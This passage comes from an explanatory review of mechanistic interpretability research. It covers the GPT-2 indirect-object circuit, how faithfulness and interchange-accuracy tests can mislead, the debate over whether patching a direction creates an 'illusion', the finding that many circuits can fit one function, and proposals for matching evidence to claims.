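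Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find sentences that should confuse the model. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the correct name too should cause errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John gives something away, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the prediction still concerned new inputs and could have failed.

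### What later tests found

Later work supports the claim that GPT-2 uses the position of the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues changed a single direction in the residual stream, just after the S-inhibition heads. When they gave it the value from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, the model chose the wrong name 75% of the time. When they replaced the whole residual stream at that point, the model chose the wrong name only 55% of the time.

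It is less certain which heads do which jobs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for the position signal in the heads of layer 8. Interchange accuracy was about zero for each head alone, and less than 20% for the two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in that layer, taken together. Wu and colleagues concluded that the signal is spread over all the layer's heads. But interchange accuracy counts only cases where the answer changes, so a head that consistently shifts the logits partway toward the other name can still score zero.

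Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the position of the repeated name from its identity. The best assignment of whole heads placed position in three of the four S-inhibition heads and identity in the fourth. Using parts of heads improved the match, but predictions of the logit difference were still typically off by about 1.4, a large error given an average difference of about 3.5.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the published circuit on 100 new prompts, replacing everything outside it with activations from other prompts. Its answer matched the full model's 99% of the time. They then made rival circuits of the same size by swapping some of its connections for others, and checked whether the circuit with more matching answers also scored higher on faithfulness.

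| Replacement used for the faithfulness score | Published circuit against a rival | Rival against rival |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Mean | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Zero | 3.9% | 19.5% |

The percentages are how often the circuit with fewer matching answers scored as more faithful. Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the unusual inputs a circuit receives when everything around it has changed. When they restored some of the original activations in 100 selected cases, the circuit with more matching answers scored as more faithful in 96.

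Their standard for a better circuit also uses resampling, which gives resampled faithfulness an advantage in the table. Matching answers also doesn't prove that a circuit is the right mechanism. Still, the results show that it is risky to choose between circuits because one has a high faithfulness score. Four automatic methods found circuits for this task and three others. When these circuits were compared in pairs, resampled faithfulness favored the circuit with fewer matching answers in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

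Automatically discovered circuits can also fail to generalize. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found in GPT-2 using sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Since 0.07 is already poor, this is evidence against that circuit, not against the one Wang and colleagues described.

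*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results on the MIB benchmark. Several methods find GPT-2 circuits whose average distance from perfect faithfulness is only 0.02. One of these methods scored 0.57 on the same task in a Qwen model, not far from the 0.72 of a random ranking. Another scoring rule rewards higher faithfulness without limit, and the winning combination of four methods averaged 2.43. Its circuits preferred the correct name more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 does, presumably because they left out components that work against that name. Such circuits may help researchers find components that improve performance, but they don't describe how the whole model behaves.

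Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to do the task with a circuit they had chosen in advance. Measuring each connection's effect separately had produced the best circuits for GPT-2, with a distance of 0.02 from the full model's behavior. In the small model, the same method ranked a true connection above a false one only 28% of the time, compared with 44% for a random ranking. So a method can find circuits that closely reproduce one model's behavior and still fail to find the right connections in another. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method had too few examples and that the effects of single connections may not predict their joint effect.

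### Many circuits for one function

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could try every circuit. One network had two layers of three neurons and returned 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. An algorithm for this function could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

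A search found 85 circuits that each gave all the right answers on their own. When each neuron was treated as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, the circuits had an average of 535.8 possible interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Another search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. It found 159 matches with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including matches for both algorithms.

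The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network.

| Neurons per layer | Median circuit interpretations | Median perfect matches to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers but did not solve the problem of multiple interpretations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

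These counts may exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and some circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. They also test each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, which shows that the circuit can do the task but not that the full network relies on it. A completeness test might eliminate some of the 85 circuits, and if two of them work in parallel, the right explanation should include both. But the 159 matches had already passed a test of intermediate steps, and Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still leaves more than one.

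### When the map does the computing

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between activations and algorithm can be any reversible function. They proved that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some such map then gives perfect interchange accuracy, under a few further conditions:

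- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be grouped to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

A map between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps can pass an intervention test even if the network doesn't compute those steps. The map can recover the original input from the activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate step from it. When a researcher changes that step, the map can convert the new value into activations that make the network give the required answer.

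The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps for the indirect-object task, using Pythia models. Their algorithm had one intermediate step, determining the order of the names. With a sufficiently flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on test examples even for models with random weights. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, rotations came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

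An untrained network is a useful control. If a method finds the algorithm there too, its score on the trained network is not evidence that training produced that algorithm. Arad and colleagues report large gains from using nonlinear maps to locate variables on the MIB benchmark. Those maps may have found variables that rotations miss, or they may have done more of the computing themselves. Applying the same kind of map to untrained copies of the models would help distinguish these explanations.

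### Activating a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching even a single direction can give misleading results. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three activations, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and returns 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The table shows two ways of patching activations from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
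| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h3 from the run on 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the direction h1 + h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch copies the sum h1 + h2 from the run on 5 and keeps the difference h1 − h2 from the run on 1. It gives the same output as replacing h3, which normally carries the signal. But h1 has no effect on the output, and h2 is always 0 in normal use. The patch uses the variation in h1 to activate h2, creating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

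They found a similar case in GPT-2, in the MLP of layer 8. Patching along a direction found there by distributed alignment search reduced the logit difference between the names by 47%, yet patching the MLP's entire activation did not reduce it at all. As with h1, much of the direction had no effect on the MLP's output. Removing that part should not matter if the direction carries the signal, but without it the reduction was only 13.5%. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 141%, enough to reverse the preference on average, and by 128% without the part that has no effect.

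Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", arguing that h3, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct, would also fail the check. In their calculation, keeping only the part of h3 that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they don't rescale this part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires. With rescaling, the output is 5, so h3 passes. The direction h1 + h2 also gives 5, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy example, because rotating the coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

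Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a null result. They note that a large percentage reduction can be trivial. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. But GPT-2 starts from a much larger logit difference, and a 47% reduction from its average lowers the odds in favor of the correct name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued, reasonably, that several such components together could reverse the answer.

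Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. They argue that such a direction may not work for any other facts, so it needs to be tested on examples not used to train it.

Part of the disagreement depends on the purpose of the explanation. A patch along a normally unused pathway may work well for controlling the model, but finding that pathway doesn't help explain how the model normally predicts "Mary".

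### Proposed remedies

Recent proposals combine several tests. *CircuitKIT* (2026) evaluates circuits in six ways because different scores can rank methods in opposite orders. *MechRL* (2026) checks whether a circuit contains components that people had already identified, whether removing it destroys the behavior, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails. These three checks catch different mistakes, but the first is only as reliable as the earlier human analysis.

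Other work concerns stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one popular method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts, and it aims to guarantee that a circuit survives changes in the data used to find it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees that a circuit stays faithful under small changes. Arad and colleagues describe a simpler approach that worked well on the benchmark. They recalculate each connection's score on many random samples of the data and discard connections that sometimes help and sometimes hurt. Stability is valuable, but it doesn't show that a circuit is correct, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

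Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving out any component. They also consider the possibility that an explanation needn't be unique. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, describe the same motion using different quantities and make identical predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network's behavior.

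This standard is sensible when competing explanations give the same predictions for every intervention that matters for the purpose. Someone who only wants to know which sentences will confuse GPT-2 may not care which heads detect the repeated name. But if two explanations predict different effects from removing a head, at least one is wrong about that intervention, and researchers can remove the head and measure the effect.

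### Matching evidence to claims

The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on what someone claims about a decomposition.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The parts add up to the output | A calculation of the sum | A remainder larger than rounding error |
| This part makes a difference to the output | An intervention on the part in the running network, on stated inputs, with a stated replacement value and a statement of which other parts could respond | No change in the output under those conditions |
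| The network produces the output by these steps | Interventions on each step that change the later steps and the output as predicted beforehand, including on new inputs, while rival explanations and untrained networks fail the same tests | A step that responds differently from the prediction, or a rival that passes equally well |
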